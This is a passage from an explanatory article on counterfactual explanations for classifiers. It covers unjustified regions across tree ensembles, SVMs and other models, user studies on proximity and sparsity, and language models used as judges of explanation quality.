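The test measures the percentage of inputs with any unjustified points in their ball, and the average percentage of the counterfactual points in the ball that are unjustified. The table gives both figures from Laugel's thesis. The support vector machine (SVM) draws a smooth curved boundary, and naive Bayes combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent.

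| Dataset | Random forest | Boosted trees | SVM | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 37 / 7 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Wine | 21 / 1 | 15 / 0 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
| Boston Housing | 63 / 16 | 62 / 14 | 29 / 6 | 44 / 7 | 25 / 3 |
| German Credit | 93 / 44 | 93 / 45 | 76 / 10 | 27 / 6 | 92 / 31 |
| Online News | 85 / 35 | 86 / 33 | 72 / 18 | 57 / 12 | 68 / 37 |
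| Recidivism | 81 / 26 | 61 / 21 | 50 / 14 | 36 / 8 | 73 / 20 |

Averaged over the six datasets, 63% of inputs had an unjustified pocket nearby in the random forests, 54% in the boosted trees and 39% in the SVMs. Laugel suggests that tree ensembles are more prone to these pockets because they combine the decisions of many weak models, which is how the pocket in the loan forest arises. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) also conclude in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* that the choice of learning algorithm heavily affects the risk.

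Despite these percentages, most explanations of forests could still be justified. The 93% of German Credit applicants may all be near the same pocket, and a search may return a point outside it. Laugel and colleagues also ran search methods on the inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactual points were unjustified. On the Boston data, 84% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were justified for the forest and 93% for the SVM. With LORE, all were justified for both models. LORE tries to change few features instead of staying close to the input, so its counterfactuals can be further away and are more likely to fall outside the pockets.

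### How far justification goes

Overfitting accounts for some of the pockets. When Laugel limited the trees in one three-tree forest to 10 levels instead of 14, a pocket disappeared by merging with a region that contained real records. On the Boston data, deeper trees also raised the average share of unjustified points. But a classifier that copies the class of the single nearest record overfits badly and has no unjustified counterfactuals, while one that takes a vote of the three nearest records can have some.

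A justified counterfactual can still be bad advice. The overfitted tree's advice to earn £3,000 less counts as justified because one real customer's data supports it. The single tree's perfect score therefore rules out only one kind of implausible counterfactual.

Laugel's results also include no neural networks. An SVM's smooth boundary resembles a network's more than a forest's does, but this resemblance is a weak basis for predicting how a network would score. Later studies measure plausibility differently for each type of model. Khouna and colleagues used isolation forests to judge counterfactuals for tree ensembles, while Pal and colleagues looked at the training records nearest to counterfactuals for networks. Because the measures differ, these results can't replace a test that uses the same measure for trees, forests and networks.

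### Do people prefer short, nearby counterfactuals?

Benchmarks often rate counterfactuals as better explanations when they are closer to the original input and change fewer features. If people agreed, models with closer and sparser counterfactuals would also have better explanations.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested this with 167 participants and 85 counterfactuals. The models predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was and whether a patient had heart disease. Each participant saw 12 counterfactuals in tables with the changed features highlighted. For each one, they said whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers were closely related, so the researchers averaged them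 into one quality score.

Over all 85 counterfactuals, the correlation between this score and either proximity or sparsity was below 0.1 in size, which is close to no relationship. The results for each dataset were less uniform:

- For mushrooms, the distance, the number of changes and two other measures had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with several of the ratings.
- For obesity, most correlations were positive. The clearest, from 0.37 to 0.52, involved other measures, such as whether the counterfactual changed the features that mattered most to the model.
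- For heart disease, none of the correlations was significant.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity, but these preferences may be the wrong way round. Their answer scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it before computing the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more and larger changes. Either way, the relationship differs between datasets. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more.

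Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of their seven measures as predictors of the ratings, but combining measures hardly improved the predictions. The example they report in detail is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best combination explained about a third of the variation in those ratings, and adding more measures made the predictions worse.

All 85 counterfactuals came from boosted trees (XGBoost) and the prototype search method, so the study tests the measures and not the effect of the model. But if one model's counterfactuals are twice as far away as another's, the results give no reason to assume that people will find them worse.

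Choudhury and colleagues found a somewhat stronger preference in a pilot study in which 20 people compared pairs of loan counterfactuals from the decision tree. They chose the closer one in about 64% of cases and the one with fewer changes in about 69%. But the researchers had picked pairs in which they thought the closer counterfactual required harder changes, so 64% is not an estimate for ordinary pairs. One participant preferred moving from a private employer to the government over asking for a smaller loan, which the researchers had not expected.

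In a second study with 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues estimated how difficult each person found each change and how large a change that person would accept. A model based on these estimates predicted 84% of choices. Two counterfactuals at the same standard distance can therefore differ a good deal in value to the same applicant, whichever type of model they come from.

### Ratings by language models

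Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as judges. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, each time in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The study covered logistic regressions, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, but not single decision trees.

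The table shows roughly how much of the variation in ratings the type of model and the judge's assigned role each account for. For each quality, it covers 9,988 ratings of text explanations.

| Quality | Type of model | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.4% | 71.1% |
| Clarity | 0.5% | 59.6% |
| Enough information | 0.5% | 21.4% |
| Help in taking the next step | 0.5% | 46.7% |
| Overall interpretability | 0.7% | 63.0% |
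| Help in trusting the model the right amount | 1.9% | 30.4% |
| Faithfulness to the model's reasoning | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Transparency of the model's workings | 28.3% | 3.7% |

The type of model barely affected how simple or useful the explanations seemed, but it strongly affected how well they seemed to reveal the model's workings (transparency). Logistic regression scored 1.57 points higher on transparency than the neural network, and the random forest 0.48 points higher.

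This looks like the distinction between a readable explanation and a readable model. But the prompt named the type of model GPT-5.4 was judging, so it may have rated neural networks lower because of their reputation, regardless of what the explanation contained. Rating the same explanations again with the model names removed or swapped would show how much the names mattered.

The comparison also pools five kinds of explanation. Only DiCE produces counterfactuals, while the other four describe how much each feature matters or how the prediction changes with it. DiCE's explanations had the highest ratings for clarity and for help in taking the next step, and the lowest for transparency. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer and colleagues don't break DiCE's ratings down by type of model, so we can't tell whether a forest's counterfactuals seemed clearer than a network's.

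As a check on GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people rated four explanations of predictions for one customer, one from DiCE and one from SHAP for both boosted trees and a neural network. SHAP scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. The average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a correlation of 0.69 across 32 combinations of explanation and quality. Much of that agreement could come from both giving higher marks for some qualities, such as clarity, than for others. People and GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly opposite orders on how well they helped someone take the next step (a correlation of −0.89), but four explanations are too few to establish a pattern.

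The ratings also depend on which language model is the judge. When two other models rated the same explanations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed fairly well on overall interpretability (0.67), but Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 did not agree at all (−0.02).

Training on human ratings may make a language model better at judging counterfactuals. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Domnich, Välja and colleagues collected ratings of 30 counterfactual scenarios from 206 people and trained language models to predict them. These ratings can't show the effect of the model type either, because the researchers altered some scenarios by hand to cover a wider range of quality (*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, 2025).

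Language models' ratings can reasonably be used for a first round of screening, for example to remove the most confusing of a thousand explanations before people test the rest. But they cannot replace measuring what people do with an explanation. Röber and colleagues found that explanations helped people estimate prices but not predict the model's output, which they could learn only by giving people both tasks.

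### The missing study

Nobody has yet asked people to judge counterfactuals from a tree, a forest and a network that are matched in accuracy and trained on the same data. Such a study could explain the same refused applications under all three models, using one exact search method and the same rules about which features may change. One group of participants would see only the counterfactuals, a second would also see the name of the model, and a third would see the decision paths when the model is a tree. If the first group rated the three models' counterfactuals differently, the difference would have to come from the counterfactuals themselves. A difference found only in the second group would come from the model's reputation.
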